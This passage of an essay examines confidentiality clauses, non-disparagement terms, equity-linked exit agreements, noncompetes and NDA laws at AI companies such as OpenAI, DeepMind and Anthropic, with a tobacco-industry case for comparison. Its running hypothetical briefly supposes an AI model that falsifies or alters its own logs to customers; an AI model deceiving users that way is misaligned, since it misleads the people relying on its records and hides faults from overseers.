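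If OpenAI's account is right, the case shows little about consent, because a company may dismiss people who break rules they knew about. If the researchers are right, it shows that vague rules add to an employer's power, because the employer decides afterwards what the rules meant, and staff who want to keep their jobs will avoid anything the rules might cover. On either account, the three did not get a written explanation they could contest, despite their scarce skills. Those skills may well get them other jobs, but not the access to OpenAI's models that made their work useful.

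Collective leverage doesn't seem to have reversed the decision either. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition on pacing the frontier, so plenty of staff were willing to sign a public statement. The three asked OpenAI to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns both inside and outside the company. By 23 October, OpenAI had said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which met a different request in their letter.

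| What employees wanted | Pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Google to leave Project Maven (2018) | About 4,000 signatures and several resignations | Google abandoned the project |
| Google to refuse classified Pentagon work (2026) | More than 600 signatures and public criticism | Google signed the contract |
| DeepMind to remove its non-disparagement clause (2026) | A staff discussion, a petition and press coverage | Google dropped it from new contracts and said it would not enforce it against leavers |
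| OpenAI's president to stop funding a political group (2026) | Open criticism by researchers | Brockman scrapped a $25 million donation |
| OpenAI to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns externally (2026) | A public letter from three dismissed researchers | OpenAI defended the dismissals and said that they were not about speaking out |

Companies gave way mostly when they had little to lose, and the number of signatures predicted the result poorly. These five cases can't establish a general rule because they all made the news, which leaves out successful requests that never became public. But none of these campaigns gave an individual researcher a power to publish that the company couldn't later take back.

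### Terms that change after signing

The employer's argument is based on the consent a researcher gives on the first day. But the researcher may work under the agreement for years, and what it means in practice can change a lot in that time.

DeepMind was once known for publishing freely. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers. Papers on generative AI that it considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Some staff said the company was reluctant to release results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'.

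In October 2025, The Information reported that Meta had added another layer of review at FAIR, a laboratory it had long promoted as open, and that the change had upset researchers there. Yann LeCun, who founded the laboratory, reportedly considered resigning over it. In November he announced that he was leaving to start a company, mainly to pursue his own approach to AI. Few researchers could raise the money to do the same.

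The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. eWeek connects his departure and at least one other to complaints that the company was playing down the economic harms of AI. WIRED reported that he told colleagues in a parting message that the team faced a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI disputed that picture and said it had expanded its economic research.

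None of these companies needed its staff to sign anything new, because an employer can go from approving most papers to approving few under the same confidentiality clause. An employer can fairly answer that the contract gave it this discretion from the start, that researchers who wanted a guaranteed right to publish should have asked for one, and that those who relied on custom knew it could change.

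That answer is good contract law, but it creates a problem for the economic argument about hold-up, because here the researcher makes the investment and the company can exploit it. Suppose Ruth turns down a university post, moves her family and accepts $50,000 a year less than a more secretive rival offered, because her new employer lets its staff publish. Two years later, the company stops allowing this. It still pays her the lower salary, and she can no longer get the university post. If fear of being exploited after investing is a good reason to protect companies' investments, it is also a reason to hold companies to the publication policies they used in recruiting.

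A narrower remedy than a non-waivable right would address much of this. The contract could guarantee the review policy in force when the researcher joined, or the company could be required to offer compensation when it tightened the rules. Neither would help a researcher whose employer was secretive from the start.

### Findings nobody foresaw

Epstein in effect treats Ruth as an insurer who was paid to bear a risk. One weakness of this comparison is that an insurer doesn't have to pay when the owner burns down the house on purpose, because the premium covered accidents and the owner chooses whether to set the fire.

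An AI company has a good deal of control over how likely its researchers are to find something alarming. Ruth's promise cost her $10,000 a year when she put the yearly chance of such a finding at 2 percent. If the company then becomes less careful about safety and the chance rises to 10 percent, the promise costs her $50,000 a year. Her pay doesn't rise to match unless she renegotiates, and she may not know that the odds have changed. It is hard to describe the added risk as one she sold, because the company created it through its own carelessness and made her silence more valuable to itself.

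Liguori's case is partly like this. When she joined in 2023, she had no reason to account for a Pentagon contract that Google would sign three years later. Nimbus is a harder example for her side, because Google had won that contract in 2021 and she could have found out about it before joining. The law generally expects adults to look into an employer before they join, but not to predict how it will change.

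An employer could reply that a researcher who signs a clause as broad as xAI's knows that it covers things she can't imagine yet. That is true, so she can't claim that the company deceived her. But agreeing to a broad category is weaker evidence of what someone wants than agreeing to a known case. If the company had asked Ruth at her interview whether she would stay silent about a product on sale that falsified its own logs, she might well have refused, or at least asked for a lot more money.

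### Noncompetes and the cost of leaving

The strongest reply to complaints about changed terms is that staff are free to leave, so those who know about the new policy and keep working have accepted it in return for their salary. American courts often reason this way. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer could end a job-security policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, provided it gave reasonable notice and didn't interfere with vested benefits. It also held that the employees had accepted the new terms by continuing to work.

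In 1748, the Scottish philosopher David Hume ridiculed the similar argument that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. AI researchers choose to join their employers, and most can leave without comparable harm. Hume's example still shows that staying is evidence of consent only to the extent that a person could reasonably leave.

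Noncompetes make it harder for some DeepMind staff to leave for a rival. HR Grapevine (2025), citing former employees, reported that these last up to twelve months, usually on full salary, depending on a person's seniority and importance to the Gemini models. Google replied that its contracts match market standards and that it uses noncompetes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Paid leave is far better than an unpaid ban, but the field changes from month to month, and a researcher who spends a year away from frontier models may come back with outdated skills and no recent results.

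Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who became a vice-president at Microsoft, wrote that "every week" somebody at DeepMind contacted him "in despair" about how to escape a notice period or noncompete. His advice, quoted in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, was "don't sign these contracts". Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* suggests, in the employers' favour, that demand for experienced AI staff is high enough for people to refuse such terms. That may be true, but the people who wrote to de Freitas had evidently signed anyway. They may not be typical, since only people unhappy with their terms would have written to him.

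A researcher in London can have less bargaining power than an equally skilled colleague with the same job in California, because a noncompete may make it harder to leave. California won't enforce noncompetes, and in 2023 it extended that rule to agreements made elsewhere. British courts may enforce one that is reasonable in length and scope.

Suppose that Ruth values the freedom she would lose under a tighter review policy at $50,000 a year and expects to work under it for four years, a total loss of $200,000. If a year out of the field would cost her $400,000 in career prospects, she will stay. Her decision shows only that she values the lost freedom at less than $400,000, not that she thinks the new terms are fair or that she would have accepted them for the same salary when she was still choosing between offers. Unvested equity would raise the cost of leaving further.

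Leaving also may not restore what she lost. When DeepMind and Meta both tighten their publication reviews in the same year, a researcher who moves between them still faces stricter review under her new manager. A noncompete wouldn't normally stop her from going to a university, where she could publish new work freely, but she would give up most of her computing power and her access to the models she wanted to study.

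The argument from staying is much stronger against people who join after the rules changed. Someone who accepts a job at OpenAI or DeepMind now can read about the embargoes and dismissals before signing, so they can hardly claim to be surprised by strict control over research.

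## Silence tied to equity

Anyone joining OpenAI today can read about its dismissals first, but until May 2024 few recruits could have known what the company would ask them to sign when they left. By the time they left, a large part of their pay was in equity that OpenAI controlled, which gave it a way to enforce silence without going to court. A company that relies on a confidentiality clause has to sue a former employee who breaks it, but if it can cancel her equity, she has to sue instead.

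### How a company can use equity this way

Suppose Ruth's grant vests a little every month. At a listed company, vested shares normally go into her own brokerage account, where the company can't easily take them back. At a private company, her units stay on a register kept by the company or a holding company, and the equity documents determine what happens to them.

Those documents may let the company take vested units back. If it has to pay a fair price for them, Ruth loses only their future growth, but if it can cancel them for nothing, she loses the full value of units she probably thought were securely hers.

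The company can then require departing employees to sign a release if they want to keep their units. In an ordinary release, the employee gives up legal claims against the employer, such as a claim for unfair dismissal. But the company drafts the release and can add a promise never to criticise the company. If Ruth won't make that promise, she can't sign the release, and she could lose her units.

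A company that controls who can sell in its tender offers can put pressure on people to stay silent without cancelling their equity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company listed its shares, states that its ordinary stock had no public market. Suppose the same is true of Ruth's company. She could sell $1.5 million of units in a tender offer this year, but the company excludes her, and she has to wait five years for a stock-market listing. If she discounts by 15 percent a year for the delay and the risk, the exclusion halves what her units are worth to her now, to about $750,000, though the company can still truthfully say that she owns all of them.

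### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Piper (2024) revealed OpenAI's exit agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published by the news outlet Vox on 17 May 2024. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, she wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

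Five days later, Vox published the documents. In a separation letter, OpenAI told departing employees with vested units that they had to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". The holding company's incorporation documents contained the same condition. They also let the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero and decide who could take part in tender offers. Under those terms, if OpenAI had dismissed Ruth for publishing her paper, she could have lost her vested $2 million as well as her unvested $3 million.

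In practice, departing employees often had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox examined, the exit papers expired after seven days. One person asked for another week to review them, and OpenAI refused. Another asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI warned that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a long document, even for someone who can easily afford the fees.

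One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI stopped mentioning cancellation and told him he would be ineligible for future tender offers. When Vox asked, the company replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect that to change.

Most people signed, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who left in April 2024, did not. He said the equity he was giving up would have made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Refusing to sign left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted when it hired him still barred him from disclosing its secrets.

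Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first report. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. He also said he hadn't known about the provision and should have. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman signed the holding company's papers in April 2023 and that other senior executives signed the exit letters, which made his denial harder to believe. Executives do sign things they haven't read closely, but Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the story broke.

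OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the promise, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. It also told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. If that is true, Kokotajlo didn't lose his equity, but he had no way of knowing in April that he would keep it.

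### Secrecy about the agreement

The secrecy term made a former employee's silence even harder to interpret, because outsiders couldn't find out who had signed. The post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and at first found only five who had publicly reported being released. Several people on its list later evaluated AI models or advised on policy, some at government institutes. One commenter replied that officials in such jobs avoid criticising particular companies anyway, so the agreement might have changed little. That is plausible for their public statements, but the public still had an interest in knowing that an evaluator had promised never to criticise a company they were evaluating.

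Another former employee wanted to announce his release but realised he was still forbidden to acknowledge the agreement. He asked OpenAI's human-resources department for permission and got it. The release emails varied. Some people were told that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, while others were freed only from their promises not to criticise the company or recruit its staff.

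The former employee now at METR doubted whether her own email had any legal effect, since the original agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides. A court would probably be reluctant to let OpenAI sue someone who had relied on its assurance. Still, she was unsure about the email, as she had been about the agreement.

### Whether the promise was binding

In contract law, what each side gives is called consideration, and something a person already owes doesn't normally count. If the company owes Ruth last month's salary, paying it can't count as consideration for a new promise of silence. Her vested units look much the same, because she earned them by working and the company gave her nothing by letting her keep them.

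*Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument and concludes that the agreement was completely unenforceable. According to the post, the only warning staff had was a line in the employment contract that would make them forfeit vested units if they refused to sign a general release. Its author hadn't seen the contracts or researched California law, so the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The METR employee later got legal advice that the agreement as a whole was unlikely to be enforceable.

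That line in the employment contract is OpenAI's best answer. If the original grant made the units conditional on a release, Ruth had a right to them only if she signed, and the company gave her something real when it let her keep them. Courts in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, have been sympathetic to such conditions. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the state's Supreme Court let a partnership withhold money from former partners who had gone to work for competitors, because they had agreed to that condition in the partnership agreement. Later that year, in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, it confirmed that the same approach could apply to stock granted to employees.

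But the people in those cases had agreed in advance to the condition they later broke. OpenAI's staff had agreed to sign a general release, which most people would take to mean giving up the right to sue. California law allows a written release to take effect without new consideration, but a promise to stay silent for life is a new obligation, not a release. So the answer seems good for the part of the document in which Ruth gives up legal claims, but poor for the part in which she promises never to criticise the company.

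OpenAI could have argued that the holding company's documents gave it complete discretion over vested units, so that nobody had ever owned them securely. That argument would support the exit agreement but undermine the original promise of equity. Lawyers call a promise illusory if one side may ignore it at will, and an illusory promise can't support a contract. If the promise of equity was illusory, OpenAI had paid its staff very little for several years of work. Courts usually avoid such results by requiring a company to use its discretion in good faith, and it is hard to see good faith in using it to extract a lifelong promise that nobody mentioned at the start.

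Consideration is a weak protection because courts rarely ask whether a payment was big enough. A company could provide new consideration by adding $1,000 to the exit package.

The remaining doctrine is duress, where the size of the threat does matter. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), a developer owed an excavation firm about $72,000 and made a final offer of $50,000 in return for a release. The firm was facing ruin and signed under protest. A California appeals court let it collect the rest because the developer had wrongfully used the firm's desperation to avoid paying a debt. A departing employee who signs away the right to speak to keep what OpenAI already owes them is in a similar position.

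The comparison is imperfect because a leaver with good job offers isn't facing ruin, and could refuse to sign and sue for the units. Courts often treat a workable lawsuit as a reasonable alternative to giving in. But someone with seven days to decide may not have time to find out whether a lawsuit would work. Duress also only makes a contract voidable, so the signer has to object to it, and may lose the chance by waiting for years. A promise made without consideration was never binding, so the signer doesn't have to object to it.

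Both arguments depend on what the grant documents allowed. If the company had no right to cancel Ruth's units, the threat was wrongful and letting her keep them was no benefit. If it did have that right, it was threatening to do something lawful, and letting her keep them was a benefit worth $2 million. I think a court would more likely have sided with the employee about the ban on criticism, but it's easy to see why nobody wanted to risk their equity to find out.

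### Paying for silence openly

Suppose instead that the company offers Ruth $200,000 when she leaves, on top of everything she has earned, if she promises not to criticise it. She can refuse and be no worse off. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Nozick distinguished threats from offers roughly by whether a proposal makes someone's options worse or better than they would otherwise have been. By that test the $200,000 is an offer, but a proposal to let her keep her own $2 million if she stays silent is a threat, unless the $2 million was never fully hers.

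| Arrangement | When Ruth learns of the condition | What she gets for her silence | What happens if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grant that openly depends on lasting silence | Before she takes the job | Whatever extra pay she can negotiate | She works elsewhere |
| OpenAI's exit papers before the change | When she leaves | Units she has already earned | She may lose them |
| Severance pay for silence | When she leaves | New money | She keeps all she has earned |

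A defender of freedom of contract can accept the open grant and the severance pay and still reject what OpenAI did. Epstein's argument about paid risk doesn't apply, because recruits who don't know their equity depends on lifelong silence won't ask for more equity in return, so the company gets their silence without paying for it.

Anthropic's practice in 2024 was closer to paying severance in exchange for silence. In July of that year, McCandlish wrote that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said Anthropic had decided this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since June. He also said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

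He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his had been quite clear, since it explicitly forbade him to discuss its existence, though Anthropic had since released him. So Anthropic had apparently bought silence with new money, which is a real difference from OpenAI, but at least one of its agreements had the same secrecy. (DeepMind's lifetime clause wasn't tied to equity either.)

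### What speaking would cost

A former employee with $1.5 million in vested units might want to publish a critical article. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company would cancel her units in response, publishing has an expected cost of $150,000. She might get some professional credit, but most of the benefit goes to customers and other people who will never pay her for it. If publishing is worth $5,000 to her, it makes financial sense only if she thinks the chance of losing her units is below one in 300.

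The expected cost understates the deterrent for someone whose savings are mostly in one company. Suppose the $1.5 million is 85 percent of her net worth, the share Kokotajlo reported. Economists commonly assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, a 10 percent chance of losing the units is as bad for her as a certain loss of about $305,000, roughly twice the expected cost.

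OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled vested equity is relevant, but it doesn't show that the 10 percent was too high, because the company has nobody to punish if nearly everyone signs and keeps quiet. Departing employees had to estimate what OpenAI would do to someone who spoke out or refused to sign, and its own representatives were telling them that their equity was at stake.

However, the METR employee wrote that concern about financial penalties had never affected her decisions. It hadn't occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, and she had assumed that the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought signing had probably still had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted with confidential information. This is only one account, and she had sold her units by then, but it suggests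 that a promise can keep a conscientious person quiet even if no court would enforce it.

### A stake in good news

Equity also discourages criticism when there is no non-disparagement clause. If Ruth's paper lowered the value of her company by 2 percent, her $5 million in vested and unvested units would fall by $100,000. A 10 percent chance of being dismissed for publishing, and so losing her $3 million in unvested units, would add about $300,000 to her expected loss. A law that voided every non-disparagement clause would not prevent either loss, and only protection from dismissal would reduce the larger one.

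Her colleagues would lose money too. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion in equity when the company listed its shares (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, though the typical holding may be far smaller. If a paper lowered the share price by 1 percent, the staff would together lose $2.3 billion. Researchers who wouldn't hesitate to give up their own money might still hesitate to make their colleagues lose money.

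Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found signs that stock options discourage employees from reporting misconduct in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016). Companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while misreporting their finances, and those that granted more were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. The study can't rule out that other differences between the companies explain this result, and it concerns accounting rather than research.

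Employers can reply that stock is meant to make staff care about the company's value, and that shareholders have reason to want flaws found early. Suppose publishing a flaw now would cut the share price by 5 percent, while staying silent leaves a 30 percent chance of a scandal that would cut it by 20 percent. The expected loss from silence is 6 percent, so an employee who has to hold her shares for years does better if the flaw is published now, but one who can sell next month does better if it is published after she sells. The effect of equity on openness therefore depends partly on when staff can sell.

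### Tender offers and Anthropic's listing

OpenAI is still a private company, so its staff depend on tender offers to sell their shares. In June 2024, CNBC reported that in at least two earlier offers the company had let former employees sell up to $2 million each, against $10 million for current ones, and that it had now decided to set the same limit for both groups. *IPO前再套现*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the latest sale, in August 2026, was worth about $7 billion and was open to current and former staff. The sale valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Former staff are better off than they were under the old terms, but a policy of including them is weaker than a right to sell, because the company could change it before the next offer.

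Anthropic also ran a tender offer in 2026, before it went public. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reports that outside investors bought the shares and that current and former employees with at least a year's service could sell.

Anthropic lost most of this power when it went public. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026). Once a researcher's shares have vested and any restrictions on selling have ended, she can sell them through a broker to people who don't care what she has said about her employer.

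The main temporary restriction is the lock-up, an agreement not to sell shares for a set period after a listing. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that these sales were capped at 10 percent of the group's locked-up holdings. More shares, including those of other holders, become eligible for sale on 15 December, on three dates in January and February, and then in stages over about a year after the company reports its results.

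A lock-up delays sales but is a poor tool for punishing a critic. Its dates are in a public prospectus, and the first release covered former staff along with current ones, so Anthropic couldn't quietly add a new condition for one person. However, the law firm Cooley notes in its model prospectus wording, *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, that shares from staff plans remain subject to vesting restrictions after a listing. A researcher whom Anthropic dismissed for publishing would still normally lose any unvested shares.

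If a company is listed, insider-trading law also affects the decision. An employee who knows something important about the company that investors don't know generally can't sell shares until it becomes public. If Ruth's company were listed and her finding were serious enough to lower its share price, she might be unable to sell her shares for as long as the company kept the finding secret. That would give her a financial reason to want it published, though she would then sell at the lower price.

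Preset trading plans could remove that reason. People with these plans fix the timing, amount and price of their sales in advance, while they have no inside information, and the sales can generally go ahead whatever they learn later. Anthropic considered requiring all its employees to use them, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO, The Information reports*, which doesn't give a final decision. Such a rule would protect staff from accusations of insider trading. But a researcher who found a flaw halfway through her plan could keep selling at prices that didn't reflect it, and would lose money on every remaining sale if she published. US securities rules limit how far companies can impede reports to the regulator, but they don't compensate her for a fall in the price of her shares.

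## The interests of people outside the contract

Suppose instead that Ruth's company had shown her the confidentiality clause before she accepted the job, let her lawyer negotiate it, paid what she asked for her silence and left her equity alone. She could hardly complain about being held to that promise. But the company's customers never agreed to it, and they still don't know that the model alters its logs. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of a bargain that falls on people who took no part in it.

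### When silence costs more than it saves

Let *v* be what the freedom to publish is worth to Ruth, *c* what her publishing would cost the company, and *e* the net benefit of publication to everyone else. Whenever *c* is greater than *v*, the company will buy her silence for a sum between the two. But publication changes total welfare by *v* + *e* − *c*, so silence is a net loss whenever *v* + *e* is greater than *c*. When *c* is greater than *v* but less than *v* + *e*, the bargain is therefore good for both parties but bad overall.

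If *v* is $50,000 and *c* is $200,000, Ruth and the company might settle on a payment of $100,000, which leaves each of them better off than if she published. They would settle on the same figure whatever *e* was, unless one of them cared about outsiders.

| Net benefit to outsiders (*e*) | *v* + *e* | Cost to the company (*c*) | Overall effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | $200,000 | Loss of $850,000 |
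| $100,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 | Gain of $50,000 |
| −$500,000 | −$450,000 | $200,000 | Gain of $650,000 |

The first row might describe 10,000 customers who would each avoid $100 of damage if they knew about the altered logs. In the second row, outsiders would also gain from the paper, but by less than it would cost the company, so it isn't enough to point out that the public would benefit. The break-even point is an *e* of $150,000.

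The third row describes a paper that spreads dangerous knowledge, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a cyberattack. The confidentiality clause then protects outsiders as well as the company. A negative *e* can justify stopping a paper even when both sides want to publish it. If the attack paper would cost the company only $20,000, the company would let Ruth publish it, because she values publishing at $50,000, and other people would bear the $500,000 of harm. Anyone who defends a publication right by appealing to outsiders' interests also has to accept limits on publication that protect those interests.

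The company's own estimate of *c* may also overstate what society loses. If $120,000 of the $200,000 is profit from customers who would switch to a better model, a rival, who is also an outsider, gains some of what the company loses. Defenders of confidentiality can respond that if companies cancelled useful research because they expected papers like Ruth's, outsiders would lose the benefits of that research, which would reduce *e*.

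### Why outsiders don't pay for disclosure

The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic answer to arguments about externalities in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that if people could bargain without cost, they would reach the arrangement with the highest total value, whoever started with the legal right. Ruth's 10,000 customers could offer the company $30 each. The company would collect $300,000 for a disclosure that costs it $200,000, each customer would be $70 better off, and no law would have to override a contract. Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free, and much of his article is about the consequences.

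In this case the bargain can hardly begin, because the customers don't know there is anything to buy. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) points out that employers and staff often sign NDAs before there is any information to hide, and that outsiders can't put a price on information they don't know about. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. A company that offered to sell its customers the details of a serious flaw would already have told them the most important part, that the flaw exists.

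Even customers who suspected a flaw would each rather let others pay for its disclosure, like the polluter's neighbours in Calabresi and Melamed's example. Such a market would also reward companies for having flaws to disclose.

A large buyer, such as a bank that spends millions of dollars on a model, can insist on seeing the test results before it signs. But it would probably have to promise to keep them confidential, and the applicants whose loans it used the model to assess would be no better informed.

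Customers might instead protect themselves by assuming the worst about any company that silences its researchers. A company with a good model would then gain by letting its staff speak, and its rivals would have to follow. deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, explain why this tends not to happen with ordinary NDAs, which cover an estimated 57 percent of US employees. When most employers use NDAs, people learn little from the absence of complaints about any one employer. A company that drops them alone suffers the full damage from its staff's complaints and gets no credible sign of quality. Similarly, the first frontier AI company to let its researchers publish every flaw might look more dangerous than its secretive rivals.

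### What happened when states limited NDAs

The best evidence that nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) affect outsiders comes from employment laws. After the #MeToo movement drew attention to NDAs that hid sexual harassment, California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using them to conceal various kinds of unlawful conduct at work, in laws that took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) used these laws to find out what NDAs had been suppressing. They compared reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, between industries that rely heavily on NDAs and those that use fewer, in these states and elsewhere.

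The average employer's rating fell by about 6 percent after the laws, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works. Mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent. Reviewers wrote about 8 percent more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros". Ratings fell mainly at companies that already had low ones, so it became easier to tell good employers from bad.

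The laws probably didn't make workplaces worse. In the 2022 version of their paper, Sockin and colleagues interpret the results as people reporting experiences they would otherwise have kept quiet about. If that is right, NDAs had been misleading job seekers and making it harder for better employers to stand out, though neither group had signed the agreements. In the same version, Sockin and colleagues attribute 20 to 30 percent of the effect on ratings to news coverage of NDAs around the time the laws passed, rather than to the laws themselves.

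Investors seem to have been missing information too. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compared press coverage of companies based in the three states and companies based elsewhere from 2018 to 2021. After the laws, journalists wrote more negative articles about companies in the three states, mostly on subjects such as lawsuits and social responsibility, and cited employees or anonymous sources more often. Share prices also reacted more strongly to the negative articles, which suggests that the articles contained information new to investors.

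In an early draft, deHaan and colleagues examine whether employers behaved better under laws that 13 states passed from 2018 to 2020. They compared sites of the same company in states with and without such laws. Working conditions, including safety, improved at the affected sites, and vacancies there were filled faster. Profitability also rose, but that evidence is weaker because the researchers had no profit figures for each site and had to compare whole companies. If that result holds up, employers as a group gained from a restriction that none of them had reason to adopt alone.

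Some effects were bad for outsiders. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026) found in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* that laws weakening NDAs in harassment cases reduced the hiring of women at startups by about 8 percent, although startups also promoted more women. Some employers may have avoided hiring people they thought likely to bring a complaint. An AI company could likewise respond to a publication right by hiring fewer people who want to study how its models fail.

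It is uncertain how far these findings apply to research. The mechanism should be similar, since the fear of a lawsuit discourages bad news much more than good news and so gives outsiders too favourable a picture. But the laws still protected trade secrets, and Holstead and colleagues found no change in financial news, so these studies can't show what happens when staff may disclose commercially valuable information. A company may have a good reason to hide test results, while it has no legitimate interest in hiding harassment. Researchers are also easier to identify. The increase in news came from companies with many employees, where it is harder to trace a leak, but only a few people could have written Ruth's paper, and she would want her name on it. The studies give good reason to think that *e* is positive for silence about misconduct, but they don't put a dollar value on it or estimate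 it for research.

### Victor DeNoble's nicotine studies

A case from the tobacco industry is much closer to Ruth's. In April 1980 Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a chemical that would affect the brain as nicotine does but do less harm to the heart. DeNoble took the job because he thought the work could make smoking safer, and he signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement. He later testified under oath in the US government's lawsuit against the industry (*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*) that for about two years his managers forbade him to discuss the work with colleagues outside the project, and the rats arrived at night or very early in the morning.

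To compare nicotine with possible substitutes, DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele needed a good test of whether rats would work to get nicotine. They put each rat in a chamber with two levers, one that did nothing and one that sent a dose of nicotine into the rat's vein. The rats kept pressing the nicotine lever. They stopped when given a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, but not when given one that blocks its effects only in the rest of the body. The rats were therefore pressing the lever for nicotine's effects on their brains.

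The experiment used 18 rats, and nicotine was a weaker reward for them than cocaine. DeNoble also told his managers that rats will work for some drugs that aren't addictive, so the result didn't prove that nicotine was addictive. But government scientists used the same procedure to test whether people were likely to abuse a drug, and tobacco companies maintained that nicotine was not addictive.

DeNoble asked permission to publish in the autumn of 1982. Several levels of management and the legal department reviewed the paper, and the company approved it in January 1983. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it and planned to print it that September. In July, DeNoble's managers told him to withdraw it. He recalled one of them saying that the work was sensitive and that headquarters thought the timing was wrong. By then he had presented his research in New York, where a senior executive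 asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". Lawyers had also spent months copying the laboratory's documents.

His managers at Philip Morris did encourage him to publish one study, which found no change in the rats' behaviour when he stopped giving them nicotine. At the time, scientists regarded withdrawal symptoms as a classic sign of dependence, so this result helped the company. Anyone who saw only that study would have learned something true but got the wrong impression of what the laboratory had found.

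In April 1984 the company closed the laboratory without warning and told DeNoble to kill the animals. He was told the work was "inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation". In 1985 he asked again for permission to publish, and the company refused. The following year he and Mele sent two papers to the journal anyway and spoke at two conferences. After each talk a company lawyer wrote to remind DeNoble of his agreement, and in the second letter threatened action if he broke it again. One of the papers had already gone to press. DeNoble withdrew the other, on the lever-pressing experiment, for the second time.

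When investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contacted him in 1994, almost ten years after he had left for another employer, he told them he had signed a secrecy agreement. He testified to Congress that April. *Psychopharmacology* published the lever-pressing study in 2006.

The loss to smokers is hard to estimate. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* quotes Jack Henningfield, a government expert on addiction, who said the withdrawal had set the field back at least six years, until Canadian researchers did similar work. In *Nicotine maintains robust self-administration in rats on a limited-access schedule*, Corrigall and Coen (1989) did report much the same result, including the difference between the two blocking drugs. But at least three earlier publications had described rats giving themselves nicotine, and the US surgeon general declared nicotine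 addictive in 1988 without DeNoble's paper. A single study of rats might not have persuaded many smokers to quit, but roughly 50 million Americans smoked at the time, so even one in 10,000 would have been 5,000 people.

Philip Morris had a strong claim under both property rights and contract. Even Henry Waxman, the congressman who made the paper public in 1994, said that the company owned the research because it owned the laboratory and employed the researchers. He thought it probably had no legal duty to publish, only a moral one. Philip Morris replied that it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and that some of his nicotine studies had been published, but it wouldn't comment on this one. DeNoble evidently understood the agreement, since he asked for permission before he broke it. The best objection to enforcing the agreement was that his silence could harm smokers.

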